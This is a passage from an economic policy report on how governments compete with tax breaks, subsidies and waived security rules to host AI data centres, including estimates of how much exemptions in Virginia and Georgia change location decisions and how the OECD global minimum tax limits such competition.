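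This result depends on the model's assumptions. Yasar (2025), in *International Commodity-Tax Competition and Asymmetric Producer Prices*, let pre-tax prices differ between the two countries and found that a common tax rate can then help the small country, while a minimum rate can reduce a country's revenue.

The models describe competition for paper profits better than competition for data centres. Companies can book almost unlimited profits in a small country, but a one-gigawatt data centre may need more electricity than the whole country uses. The models' account of why newcomers bid still applies, because a host with no data centres loses no current revenue by exempting them, whereas Virginia gives up tax on many servers that would probably be there anyway. Established hosts should therefore be the first to turn against their exemptions, while newcomers keep bidding, and Virginia's budget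 dispute fits that pattern.

### Do governments copy each other's tax cuts?

In most of these models, a host government's best response to a neighbour's tax cut is to cut its own taxes. Devereux observed in *Tax Competition* in the early 2010s that corporate tax rates in the rich countries of the OECD had been falling for three decades, as one would expect if governments were matching each other's cuts. But governments may also cut taxes at the same time because they hear the same advice or face the same recession.

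Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008), in *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?*, tried to separate these explanations using data on 21 countries from 1982 to 1999. They estimated that when the average headline rate elsewhere fell by one percentage point, a country cut its own by about 0.7 points. They also found that headline and average rates responded more strongly than the tax on an additional dollar of investment, as one would expect if governments were competing for whole plants and head offices.

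Tests that use sudden changes in the law tend to find less copying. Lyytikäinen (2012) studied Finland, where the central government raised the minimum rate of local property tax in 2000, forcing some municipalities to raise theirs. Neighbouring municipalities did not respond, even though the usual statistical method had suggested strong copying in the same data. Parchet (2019) found that Swiss municipalities tended to lower their income tax when a neighbour raised its own.

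Houses can't move and most families rarely do, so these local taxes may be a poor guide to offers made to multinational companies. Still, the Finnish result is a good reason to distrust evidence that shows only that neighbours have similar policies. Most American states now give data centres tax exemptions, which could be because states match each other's policies or because the same few companies lobby in every state capital.

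### Can some hosts coordinate without the others?

Whether governments match each other also determines whether a group of them can gain by coordinating. Konrad and Schjelderup, in *Fortress Building in Global Tax Competition*, found that when only some countries harmonise their taxes on capital, all countries gain, including the outsiders, if tax rates are strategic complements. This means that a country wants a higher rate when others have higher rates. The group raises its rates, some capital leaves, and the outsiders, now under less pressure, raise their rates as well. If outsiders instead respond as the Swiss municipalities did, more capital leaves and the group may be worse off than without the agreement.

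Agrawal compared several kinds of coordination in a model with three jurisdictions, two of equal size and one larger or smaller, each trying to raise as much revenue as it can. A coalition of two that sets its own common rate generally raises more total revenue than a minimum rate for all three, and a minimum rate raises more than complete harmonisation. This is because negotiators usually choose a harmonised or minimum rate between the rates that competition has already pushed down, while a coalition can set its rate above all of them.

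These results concern revenue and don't guarantee that any government will join. In Agrawal's model, unequal partners form a coalition without side payments only if they are fairly similar in size. *Who benefits from partial tax coordination* (2013) reports that Michael Keen and Kai Konrad, who surveyed the field, argued that regional blocs, including some in Central America and in eastern and southern Africa, had tried to limit corporate tax competition with limited success. It also cites a theoretical reason, which is that with more than two states, the only stable outcome may be an agreement that leaves some of them out.

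### Bidding for a single plant

Slattery (2023), in *Subsidy Competition as an Auction*, argues that a contest over a megadeal needs a different model, the English auction, in which bidders keep raising their offers until only one is left. Companies tell each state what its rivals have offered, so a state can respond, and North Carolina's internal reports record the details of competing packages. In 2008, Volkswagen chose Chattanooga for a car plant after Tennessee offered more than $550 million and Alabama offered at least $400 million.

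The company adds each subsidy offer to the profit it expects to make in that place and chooses the highest total, so it may turn down the largest subsidy. Each host bids up to what the plant is worth to it and then drops out.

For example, a company might expect a plant to make a profit of 100 in host A and 90 in host B, before any subsidy. Host A values the jobs and tax from the plant at 30, and host B values them at 35. Without subsidies, the company would choose A. With bidding, B offers up to 35, which would give the company 125. A has to match that total, so it pays 25 and wins the plant.

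The company would have gone to A anyway, so the subsidy only transferred money from A to the company. If host B's valuation rises to 45, it can offer the company a total of 135, while A can offer at most 130, so B wins by paying a subsidy of 40.

| Case | Location | Subsidy | Company's total | Winning host's gain after subsidy | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bidding | A | 0 | 100 | 30 | 130 |
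| Bidding, B values the plant at 35 | A | 25 | 125 | 5 | 130 |
| Bidding, B values the plant at 45 | B | 40 | 130 | 5 | 135 |

Bidding is efficient in the last case because it moves the plant to the host where the company and the host together gain most, which raises the combined gain from 130 to 135. But hosts as a group gain only 5 instead of 30, and the company takes the rest.

The gain of 5 can easily disappear, because raising tax usually costs residents more than the money it brings in, as in the capital tax model above. If every dollar of subsidy costs residents $1.30, host A can afford to offer only 23 and host B about 35. Host B still wins, with a subsidy of 33, but the combined gain is 125, less than the 130 that A and the company would have shared without bidding.

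Politics can have the same effect. Suppose the plant is really worth 30 to B's residents, but the governor would pay 45 because an opening ceremony helps in an election. The plant moves to B, where the combined gain is only 120. Where the company's owners live also matters. When two Indian states bid for an American company, each state may be acting sensibly, yet much of the subsidy leaves India.

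These examples assume that every host knows what the plant is worth to it. If the plant would be worth the same to all of them but each has only an estimate of that value, the host with the most optimistic estimate tends to win and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, estimated the auction model for large American subsidy deals and found that competition raised the combined gain by less than 5 per cent compared with a ban on subsidies. Competition between states gave all of the surplus to companies. Microeconomic Insights' *Bidding for Firms*, a summary of the same research, reports that states paid companies more than $40 billion and got about $13 billion of additional value in return. The data cover about 400 deals from 2002 to 2017. Counting companies' spending on site-selection consultants reduces the overall gain from 4.3 to 1.2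 per cent, and slight over-optimism by the states would eliminate it.

Slattery estimates that under a ban, many states in the Midwest and the South would lose most of the companies they had attracted with subsidies, while Virginia and Texas would keep all of theirs or gain some. Those two states are leading hosts of AI data centres, so they might benefit from a ban, although the deals in the study are mostly older and cover other industries.

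Ferrari and Ossa (2023) used a different model, in which consumers benefit from living near companies because goods then cost less to transport. They estimated that a full subsidy war between American states, with each state choosing its best response to the others, would reduce real income by 1.1 per cent on average, while abolishing the subsidies then in place would bring only a minimal gain. On these estimates, the states were still far from a full subsidy war, but the data predate the surge in spending on AI.

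Data centres fit the auction model imperfectly. The average deal in Slattery's data cost $150 million for 1,400 promised jobs, or about $107,000 per job, while the subsidy for Meta's site in Louisiana cost more than $6 million per job. A state is unlikely to bid that much for jobs knowingly, so most sales tax exemptions are probably open offers instead of bids. An uncapped exemption also lacks the limit at which a bidder in an auction would stop.

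### Waiving a rule instead of paying

A host can also compete by changing its rules. In Slattery's model, a company's profit in each place already reflects local regulation, and she notes that trade associations may use other states' rules as leverage when lobbying for changes.

Suppose a safety rule, such as a requirement for strong protection against the theft of an AI model, would cost the company 20 to obey. The rule is worth 100 to the world but only 5 to the host, because a thief could use the model anywhere. Waiving the rule therefore saves the company 20 and costs the host 5, a quarter of what an equally valuable cash subsidy would cost.

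In the auction where B values the plant at 45, the profits of 100 and 90 are what the company would make if it obeyed the rule. A host that waives the rule raises the company's profit by 20 but lowers its own value for the plant by 5.

| Which host waives the rule | Winner | Subsidy | Company's total | A's gain | B's gain | Loss to the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | B | 40 | 130 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
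| Only A | A | 15 | 135 | 10 | 0 | 95 |
| Only B | B | 20 | 130 | 0 | 20 | 95 |
| Both | B | 35 | 145 | 0 | 5 | 95 |

Each host does at least as well by waiving the rule, whatever the other does, so both waive it. The hosts end up as well off as if both had enforced it, but the company is 15 better off and the rest of the world is 95 worse off. An agreement between A and B to keep the rule would leave them no worse off. But each would be tempted to break it, and the rest of the world, which has the most to lose, has no part in the negotiations.

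This result depends on several assumptions, most importantly that the harm falls mostly outside the host. Waiving the rule is the cheaper offer only if it costs the host less than the 20 it saves the company. If the rule were worth 25 to the host's own residents, the host would do better to keep it and pay the company 20 in cash. Oates and Schwab (1988) reached a similar conclusion about environmental standards. In their model, competing communities choose efficient standards for local pollution as long as they can set their other taxes freely. If they have to tax capital, they relax their standards to keep capital from leaving.

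A host that is short of cash will accept more harm. Suppose waiving a rule saves the company 20. If each dollar of subsidy costs residents $1.30, the host gains by waiving the rule instead of paying a subsidy whenever the rule is worth less than 26 to them. Without cash subsidies, the temptation is greater. Host A would then offer the company 100 and host B 90, and B could win only by waiving the rule, which would raise its offer to 110. Since B values the plant at 45, it would do so even if the rule were worth 40 to its residents. An effective international limit on tax breaks could therefore increase the pressure to waive safety rules.

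Host governments can also switch from one kind of financial offer to another. In *The global minimum tax raises more revenues than you think*, Janeba and Schjelderup (2023) model the tax and find that if governments compete through fixed cash payments, higher subsidies exactly offset the revenue they gain from reduced profit shifting.

The company may also want the rule. Suppose that enforced security standards reassure customers and insurers by an amount worth 25 to the company, leaving it a net benefit of 5 after compliance costs. A host that abolished the rule would then become less attractive to the company. Many companies could adopt the standard on their own, but they may value an inspector whom customers trust. A company may also have to meet the same standard elsewhere. If it uses one design for all its data centres, a waiver might save it only 3. The host would then keep the rule,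 because it would lose 5 by waiving it.

Finally, the example assumes that the rule applies to the building. A host can't waive another government's rules on the company itself or on its products.

### What happened with environmental rules

Economists and political scientists have looked hardest for a race to the bottom in environmental policy. Critics of free trade warned that factories would move to countries with weak pollution rules and that other countries would weaken theirs in response. Wheeler (2001), in *Racing to the Bottom?*, examined air quality in the United States and in China, Brazil and Mexico, which together received most of the foreign investment in developing countries. Fine-particle pollution was falling in the major cities of all four. This is hard to reconcile with a race that ends in ever dirtier cities, though competition may still have slowed the improvement.

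Jaffe, Peterson, Portney and Stavins (1995) reviewed studies of American manufacturing and found little evidence that environmental rules had harmed its competitiveness. This was partly because compliance made up a small share of costs in all but the most polluting industries, and large differences in wages or transport costs easily outweighed it.

Companies will move to avoid a rule if it costs them enough. Greenstone (2002) compared American counties that had to meet strict federal air-quality requirements with counties that did not. Between 1972 and 1987, the more strictly regulated counties lost about 590,000 jobs in polluting industries relative to the others. Some of those jobs may have moved to the less regulated counties, so the national loss was probably smaller.

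Konisky (2007) found that American states also adjusted their enforcement of federal pollution laws in response to the states with which they competed for investment. They raised enforcement as well as lowered it when their competitors did, so the findings do not show a clear race to the bottom.

Air pollution is a favourable test because the people who breathe most of it live near the factory and can vote. The evidence is less comforting when the harm falls on outsiders, as in the waived-rule example. Sigman (2005) studied American rivers that cross state borders and found that water quality was about 4 per cent worse downstream of states that had taken over enforcement of the Clean Water Act from the federal government. The harm from a stolen or misused AI model resembles river pollution more than local air pollution, except that it can spread in any direction.

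Competition can also raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them because the market was too large to give up. Once they had designed cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist similar rules elsewhere, and some gained an advantage over rivals without them. Other states later adopted California's limits. German carmakers that already sold cleaner cars in America supported tighter standards at home.

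The California effect requires a market too valuable to abandon, a product that is expensive to make in several versions, and a rule that applies to the product wherever it is made. California's emissions limits, for example, applied to every car sold there. A large market could likewise require tests of any AI model sold to its residents, and a government hosting the data centre on another continent couldn't waive them. Rules on guards, locks or inspections at the data centre are harder to enforce from abroad, because customers can't see whether the company complied and usually only the host government, which wanted the data centre, has the right to send inspectors.

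## Do tax breaks change where data centres are built?

A government that wins a bidding contest may have subsidised a data centre that would have been built there anyway. The but-for share is the share of subsidised investment that would not have come without the subsidy. Suppose a state exempts ten identical data centres from sales tax, and companies would have built seven of them there at the full rate. The but-for share is 30 per cent, and the state gains three data centres but loses the sales tax it would have collected on the other seven.

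Nobody can directly observe what share of projects a tax break attracts, because it is impossible to know where the companies would have built without it. Published estimates range from 2 per cent for some ordinary business incentives to 90 per cent for Virginia's data centre exemption.

### Why companies' own answers are weak evidence

Companies know their own plans best, but they have a financial interest in saying that tax breaks influence them. Data centre representatives unanimously told the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, that letting the tax exemption expire would hurt Virginia's ability to attract new data centres and keep existing ones (*Data Centers in Virginia*, 2024). About 90 per cent of the industry used the exemption, but companies would have reason to claim it even if it had no effect on where they built.

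A company can also gain by seeming undecided. *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study for Georgia's state auditor, describes how Apple chose a data centre site in 2009. North Carolina looked like the favourite until Apple signalled that it preferred Virginia. North Carolina's legislature quickly passed a tax break worth an estimated $300 million over three decades, and Apple built there. Virginia then passed an exemption to look more competitive to later projects. Outsiders can't tell whether Apple had really changed its mind or was bargaining.

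Tax breaks can help a shortlisted site win a data centre, but they rarely get a site onto the shortlist. According to Justice and Shepherd, companies first rule out places prone to natural disasters, then compare infrastructure and electricity, and usually consider tax breaks only once they have a shortlist. This fits interviews for JLARC's 2019 report *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives*, in which company representatives said the tax exemption was the deciding factor when two sites had similar costs.

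### How Virginia arrived at 90 per cent

The 90 per cent figure comes from JLARC's 2019 evaluation. JLARC estimated that data centres had saved about $400 million in sales tax between fiscal 2010 and 2017, equal to 21 per cent of their estimated operating costs over 20 years. It then applied a scale that the economist Timothy Bartik had developed from incentives across the country, which estimates how much activity an incentive causes from its size relative to a company's costs. On that scale, the exemption accounted for "up to 90 percent" of the data centres' economic activity.

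The 21 per cent looks too high. If $400 million is 21 per cent of operating costs, those costs were about $1.9 billion. But the evaluation also reports that landlords and tenants of shared data centres had invested $8 billion by 2017, 69 per cent of the total, which puts investment by all data centres at about $11.6 billion. The operating costs therefore seem to leave out the buildings and servers. The exemption was worth about 3 per cent of investment and operating costs combined, and at that figure the scale would have given a much lower but-for share. This check is rough because it compares eight years of exemptions and investment with 20 years of operating costs.

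JLARC warned that its method ignored other reasons for choosing a site and that nobody could verify executives' motives. It still assumed the full 90 per cent, which was an upper limit, when it estimated that the exemption had raised private employment by an average of 7,665 jobs a year. In 2022 Georgia's evaluators, who had little data of their own, adopted Virginia's 90 per cent figure.

### Lower estimates

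Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies of business incentives in general. He concluded that typical incentives probably sway 2 to 25 per cent of the companies that receive them, and that the rest would have made a similar decision anyway. He also thought that many of the studies overestimated the share of companies swayed.

Slattery and Zidar (2020) were also sceptical in *Evaluating State and Local Business Tax Incentives*. They found that subsidies had become less closely tied to companies' investment as more places offered them, and that the evidence of benefits to other local businesses was mixed. They looked at incentives in general and did not estimate the share of data centre projects that depended on them.

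In December 2025, Georgia replaced its borrowed figure with an estimate by Justice and Shepherd. They used tax records for 34 data centres that had claimed or applied for the exemption, and a commercial database of data centres in all 50 states. Using a statistical model that allowed for exemptions in surrounding states, they estimated that Georgia's exemption accounted for 30 per cent of data centre construction there since 2022. This is one estimate for one state, but it is based on far better data than the 90 per cent figure.

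The size of the share decides whether an exemption pays for itself. Justice and Shepherd estimate that Georgia exempted $474 million of state sales tax in 2025 and collected $42 million of other state tax from the activity that the exemption caused. If that activity was 30 per cent of the total, all the data centres together yielded about $138 million. The evaluation counts the whole $474 million as a loss. But a data centre that would have gone elsewhere would not have paid Georgia's sales tax either, so the state really lost the tax on the other 70 per cent, about $332 million. Its net loss was then about $290 million. If the but-for share is b, the state breaks even when

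b × $138 million = (1 − b) × $474 million,

which gives a share of about 77 per cent. At 90 per cent Georgia would have gained about $77 million. This calculation covers state tax only, and the much higher costs that the governor's office has since projected would raise the break-even point unless other revenue rose in step.

Differences in method probably don't fully explain the gap between 90 and 30 per cent. Virginia's figures end in 2017, when fewer states had exemptions and most of the investment came from colocation companies, which build data centres and rent out space in them. In a Brookings Institution study, *New evidence on data center employment effects*, Bahar and Wright (2026) found that state incentives came to 62 per cent of investment in counties with colocation sites but only about 2 per cent in counties with hyperscale ones. The 62 per cent is implausibly high for a sales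 tax exemption, so the investment total probably leaves out many of the tenants' servers. The 2 per cent looks low for an AI site, because if servers make up 70 per cent of the cost, exempting them from a 6 per cent sales tax saves 4.2 per cent on the first purchase alone. Still, the contrast suggests that tax breaks matter more to colocation companies than to hyperscalers.

Some states nonetheless direct their tax breaks towards the largest sites. Since August 2025 Florida has limited its exemption to data centres of at least 100 megawatts, which tends to exclude smaller projects, whose location a tax break is more likely to influence.

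### What the host gains

Studies of local economies have the same problem as studies of subsidies. Companies choose counties that were already growing, so researchers who simply compare counties credit the data centre with growth that would have happened anyway. Recent studies have tried several ways to avoid this.

Bahar and Wright collected data on about 1,500 American data centres and 52 that companies announced and then cancelled. They compared places that got their first large data centre with places that nearly got one. Over the first decade, employment rose by 56 per cent in data processing and 43 per cent in telecommunications, or roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. Wages did not change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5 per cent. Their brief discloses that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings.

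Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng, whose work Georgia Tech has summarised, found larger effects by comparing counties that had opened a first data centre with similar counties that had none. According to Athens Independent's *Why better‑off cities and towns see more benefits from data centers*, employment rose by 0.9 per cent in the first three years and by about 3.5 per cent in the longer term, and wages eventually rose by 5 per cent. Their wage findings may differ from Bahar and Wright's because of the comparison group, since a county that almost won a data centre is probably more like the winner than a county no company considered. Yue and Zeng also found greater gains where builders, suppliers and professional firms were already nearby, so poor rural areas, which often have the strongest reasons to bid, tend to gain least.

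Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, predicted where data centres would grow from features that existed long before the AI boom, including distance to long-haul fibre-optic cables. They found that data centres brought lasting gains in employment and the number of businesses, along with higher house prices and more water use. Their method works only because old cable routes help predict where data centres go, which is evidence that tax law can't create all of a state's advantages.

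Researchers disagree about how data centres affect electricity prices. According to Hong, Yue and Zeng found that prices rose about 5 per cent after a data centre opened. Alvarez and colleagues found a delayed increase. The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) compared areas whose bills had been similar before a data centre opened and estimated an increase of about $0.90 a month, too small to distinguish from chance. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data centers were actually making electricity costs cheaper*, reported that data centres had been lowering costs but that the scale of new building threatened to end this.

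These findings can be reconciled because a large new customer helps to pay for a grid with spare capacity but raises costs once the utility has to build more. In 2024 JLARC found that Virginia's data centres were paying the full cost of serving them, but estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill from Dominion Energy, a Virginia utility, by 2040.

### A financial model of ten countries

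Phillips-Robins and colleagues approached the question from the investor's side. They modelled the same 100-megawatt AI data centre in the United States, Canada, India, South Korea, Australia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and four European countries: Finland, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. In each country they estimated its lifetime value, which is what all its future cash flows are worth today. If C is the cash flow after costs and tax in year t, and E is average yearly earnings before tax and depreciation, the calculation is roughly

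lifetime value = sum of C ÷ 1.06^t over 12 years + 8E ÷ 1.06^12.

The 1.06 reflects an assumed cost of capital of 6 per cent a year after inflation. The second term covers everything after year 12 and is worth about four years' earnings in today's money. The model assumes that the operator initially charges $10 an hour for each Nvidia GB200 chip, keeps the chips busy 70 per cent of the time and replaces them every four years. It also averages two cases, one in which the operator waits for a grid connection and one in which it starts with gas turbines on the site.

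A site in the United States comes out at about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value various changes would remove.

| Change to the US site | Loss of lifetime value |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | $877 million |
| Delay of 12 months | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| Delay of 6 months | $353 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
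| Delay of 3 months | $178 million |
| 20 per cent tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60 per cent of it | $172 million |
| Loss of the immediate federal tax write-off for equipment | $61 million |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that time to power, the time from a project's approval until its chips are running, matters most to where data centres are built and that taxes are secondary. An analyst told them that "power rules everything right now".

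A delay costs much less than the revenue of the missing months because the owner also postpones buying the chips, so in effect the whole project moves into the future. Delaying a $10 billion asset by a year at a 6 per cent discount rate lowers its present value by $566 million, close to the model's $543 million. The cost of delay in the model therefore comes almost entirely from the assumed cost of capital. A company that borrows at higher rates would lose more, as would an AI developer that falls behind its rivals while it waits. Phillips-Robins and colleagues discuss the loss from falling behind, but the dollar figures don't appear to include it.

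The model estimates that time to power is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The evidence is much better for the United States than for the other countries. The American figure is based on 20 large projects, which averaged 13 months with on-site power and 25 months on the grid. The researchers raised these to 18 and 30 months because queues have lengthened and the sample probably favoured fast projects. India's grid estimate of 39 months is based mainly on two data centres that the company Colt developed in Mumbai and Chennai. All the figures exclude the time spent finding a site and getting the first permits.

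Governments control part of the wait for power. Texas took 11 days to approve ten gas turbines for Stargate, the data centre in Abilene that OpenAI uses. In the UAE, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. Northern Virginia has one of America's most generous tax exemptions for data centres, but it is also one of the slowest places to get a grid connection, and a new data centre there may wait up to seven years.

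### Are taxes really secondary?

The ranking in the table depends on the length of the delay. A year's delay costs 60 per cent more than losing state tax incentives, but a six-month delay costs about the same. An 18-month delay costs an average of $49 million a month, and at that rate the tax package is worth about seven months of delay. The monthly cost varies because the model counts cash flows once a year.

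The tax package is also large compared with the differences between leading countries. It is worth $338 million, about 3.4 per cent of the site's lifetime value, and the UAE's advantage over the United States is 3.5 per cent. A year's delay would remove 5.5 per cent of that value and drop the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Finland, Canada and India must therefore be within 5.5 per cent of the United States, and a tax change worth 3.4 per cent could plausibly alter the order among them.

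India is the best example of how a tax break could change where data centres are built. The baseline ranking places it fifth but leaves out its tax holiday, because the government had not yet implemented it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the holiday could save an eligible 100-megawatt site more than $500 million, about as much as it would save by finishing a year earlier. They say that India could pass the United States in an optimistic case. American companies would still owe US tax on their worldwide profits, which could reduce the benefit.

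The model probably understates the value of long tax breaks. It bases the value of the years after year 12 on earnings before tax, so it leaves out tax savings on profits or new chips in those years. India's tax holiday and many American exemptions last well past year 12.

However, the model assumes that a data centre earns the same revenue everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked this against Amazon's and Google's prices for an older generation of chips. Prices in most of the ten countries were within 10 per cent of each other, but South Korea's were 23 per cent higher. In the model, 5 per cent more revenue raises lifetime value by about 8.5 per cent, so a 2 per cent price difference changes lifetime value as much as all the state tax incentives do. The order of the top five countries is therefore much less certain than the finding that a site in Germany, which has the longest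 time to power, is far behind.

Taxes are secondary to speed for countries where data centres are slow to open. On the American figures, a site that takes 18 months longer to open, as in Germany, loses $877 million, and a tax package like the American one would recover less than half of that. Among countries that build at similar speeds, a tax break can be large enough to determine where a data centre is built.

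### War in the Gulf

The estimates that put the UAE ahead leave out the war between the United States and Iran. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon cloud data centres in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. It also threatened OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi. The fighting disrupted ports that bring in building materials, and some developers changed their rules on working in person.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a short war and a prolonged one. For the short war, they assumed that a project would take six months longer, construction and other costs apart from IT equipment would rise by 10 per cent, and war insurance would cost 0.5 per cent of the investment each year. For the prolonged war, they assumed a delay of a year, a 20 per cent rise in those costs and insurance at 1 per cent. The UAE's site would then be worth 1.7 per cent less than the American one after a short war,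 and 7.8 per cent less after a prolonged one, which would put it sixth.

The table combines these results with the value of state tax incentives to show when the incentives would matter. In it, the American site with its usual tax breaks is worth 100.

| Scenario | UAE site | US site with state tax breaks | US site without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 103.5 | 100 | 96.6 |
| Short war | 98.3 | 100 | 96.6 |
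| Prolonged war | 92.2 | 100 | 96.6 |

The tax breaks change which country wins only if there is a short war. Without a war, the UAE wins with or without them, and after a prolonged war, the United States does.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues may assume too low a price for insurance. They cite an estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured, which is five times the rate in their prolonged-war scenario. The spike may have been brief, and a company as rich as Amazon could carry the risk itself. But if insurers kept charging that much for full cover, a Gulf host would need to offer far more than a typical American state does to offset the cost.

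### Between neighbouring states or between countries?

Bidding is most likely to move a data centre between American states that resemble each other. Companies can often find similar land, labour and climate across a state border, so the final candidate sites may differ mainly in tax and in when they can get power. The Tax Foundation calculated the tax on a $1 billion data centre in different states. California, the only state in its study that taxed the equipment, would charge $72.6 million in sales tax in the first year. The foundation argues that if Wyoming did the same, companies would go elsewhere, because other states have similar climates and energy costs. Uptime Institute, which advises the industry, also calls tax incentives a key factor in where large American operators build.

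Bahar and Wright take a different view of the biggest sites, arguing that power, land and fibre decide where hyperscalers build. They infer this partly from the small size of the incentives and don't directly test how a tax change would affect location. Georgia's figure of 30 per cent lies between these views. It would mean that the exemption attracts a meaningful minority of projects, but most of the money goes to companies that would have come anyway.

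The effect of a state's tax exemption also depends on what other states do. Georgia might lose some projects to Tennessee or the Carolinas if it ended its exemption alone, but its position relative to its neighbours would barely change if every state did so at once. A substantial share of a state's projects can therefore depend on its exemption, even if all the exemptions together bring the country little extra investment. Some projects could still go abroad if every state ended its exemption, since Canada and Finland are close to the United States in the Carnegie model.

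Tax breaks should move fewer projects between countries than within them, because time to power, market access and security differ more between countries. Companies that sell to users in a particular country may also have to keep some computing there, whatever another government offers. Countries compete on more equal terms for training and other work that can be done anywhere, and India's tax holiday covers this kind of exportable service. The holiday is large enough for India to compete with countries that can supply power sooner, if companies expect to keep the savings.

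## Has the global minimum tax limited the race?

India's tax holiday keeps its full value only if no other government taxes the profit that India exempts, and the global minimum tax gives other governments a way to tax it. No other worldwide agreement has gone so far in limiting tax competition, so the minimum tax is the best test so far of whether governments can stop a subsidy race by agreement.

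### How willing governments could act without the others

In October 2021, governments negotiated a 15 per cent minimum tax through the OECD for multinationals with more than €750 million of annual revenue. No government had to adopt it. According to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), a government that did so had to follow the common rules, and every member of the negotiating group had to accept that other members could apply them.

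*Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, explains that the deal's force came from the order in which governments may collect the top-up tax. The host country may collect first, if it has a domestic top-up tax. If it collects nothing, the parent company's home country may charge the tax. If the home country does not, other countries where the group operates may collect it.

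If a French-owned data centre makes $100 million of profit that falls under the minimum tax, in a host country that charges no tax, the group owes $15 million. If the host does not collect it, France does. If France had not adopted the tax, Germany could collect it from the group's German company. The group pays $15 million in each case, so the host can charge the tax itself and gain $15 million without becoming less attractive. Under the 2021 deal, a host that kept its rate below 15 per cent was mostly giving up revenue that another country would collect.

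Governments responded much as this reasoning predicts. By January 2026, more than 55 jurisdictions had adopted the minimum tax, and 46 had a domestic top-up tax, including most low-tax and no-tax jurisdictions. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda expect large revenue gains, despite earlier fears that multinationals would leave. In May, the OECD added the Bahamas, Kenya and Kuwait to its list of qualifying laws (Bloomberg Tax, *OECD Announces Pillar 2 Global Minimum Tax Common Understanding*, 2026), and Monaco published a draft law in July.

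A host country that looks only to its own interest has little reason to impose a top-up tax on a company if no other government would. Barbados seems to have followed this logic very closely. The *Pillar Two Developments Tracker* (2026) describes the country's domestic top-up tax for 2024 as conditional, and Barbadian guidance from July 2026 separates companies that face a foreign top-up tax from those that don't.

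### How American groups got their exemption

In theory, the deal could work without the United States. If an American group paid too little tax on its profits in a low-tax country, or even at home, France or Germany could collect the difference from the group's local subsidiaries. The US government objected that other countries had no right to tax profits earned outside their borders.

On 20 January 2025, at the start of his second term, President Trump issued an order saying that the global minimum tax deal had "no force or effect in the United States". The order could not stop foreign governments from taxing American groups, so Congress threatened to retaliate. Section 899, a provision in a draft of that year's main tax bill, would have put heavy extra taxes on the American income of companies from countries that applied the minimum tax to American groups. Agence Europe's *Controversial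 G7 agreement on tax treatment for US multinationals* gives the surcharge as a further 20 per cent. In June 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American groups, and in return the US authorities agreed to remove the provision.

The French economist Gabriel Zucman, who directs the EU Tax Observatory, called the bargain "pathetic and scandalous". The European Commission's spokeswoman defended it as a way to remove legal uncertainty that was discouraging European investment in the United States. Bruegel's analysis suggests that the EU had grounds to hold out, since any change to its minimum tax directive needs a unanimous vote and its members' markets are large enough to make collection from American groups practical. The EU gave way because it feared retaliation. The negotiators avoided the vote by framing the exemption as a "safe harbour", because the directive already refers to safe harbours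 that the OECD has agreed.

On 5 January 2026, 147 jurisdictions accepted the side-by-side arrangement. It lets a multinational group opt out of top-up taxes charged by countries other than the host if its home country meets several conditions, including a corporate tax rate of at least 20 per cent, a 15 per cent minimum tax based on the profits in companies' accounts, and a broad tax on foreign profits. Although the text does not single out the United States, it was the only country on the approved list at the time of the law firm A&O Shearman's guide, *The side by side package and the global minimum tax*. Other governments may apply in 2027 or 2028.

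The United States taxes its companies' foreign profits at a rate that Bruegel gives as 14 per cent, one percentage point below the global minimum. That gap matters less than how the two rates are calculated. The minimum tax requires a group to reach 15 per cent in each country separately, whereas the American tax lets it average across all foreign countries, so high taxes in one country can offset a tax holiday in another.

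American companies still owe domestic top-up taxes. The OECD recognises those taxes only if they treat companies equally, so a host cannot exempt American companies while charging everyone else. The negotiating group has also promised to review the whole arrangement by 2029, including whether more profits are being booked in low-tax places without a domestic top-up tax.

Governments committed to apply the exemption from 1 January 2026, though some need up to a year to legislate, an OECD official said in Bloomberg Tax's *OECD Says ‘Side-by-Side’ Deal Will be Applied Jan. 1 by Nations* (2026). By the end of July, Finland and Japan had enacted parts of the January package, and Germany, Norway, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom had published drafts. In May, Canada introduced a bill that would let it collect the minimum tax when neither the host nor the home country does. This backstop therefore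 still exists, but only for groups from countries other than the United States.

### What a data centre would pay

Suppose a European group owns a data centre company abroad with $5 billion of tangible assets and $600 million of yearly profit, and the host charges it no tax. At 15 per cent, the top-up tax would be $90 million. But the rules first subtract the substance carve-out, a slice of profit equal to a percentage of payroll and of tangible assets. At the long-run rate of 5 per cent, the calculation is

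0.15 × ($600 million − 0.05 × $5 billion) = $52.5 million.

Payroll makes little difference here, since 500 staff at $100,000 each would reduce the tax by only $375,000. The long-run carve-out rate does not apply until 2033. The model rules of December 2021 start the carve-out for tangible assets at 8 per cent and lower it in steps. The 2026 rate is 7.4 per cent, which gives a top-up tax of $34.5 million.

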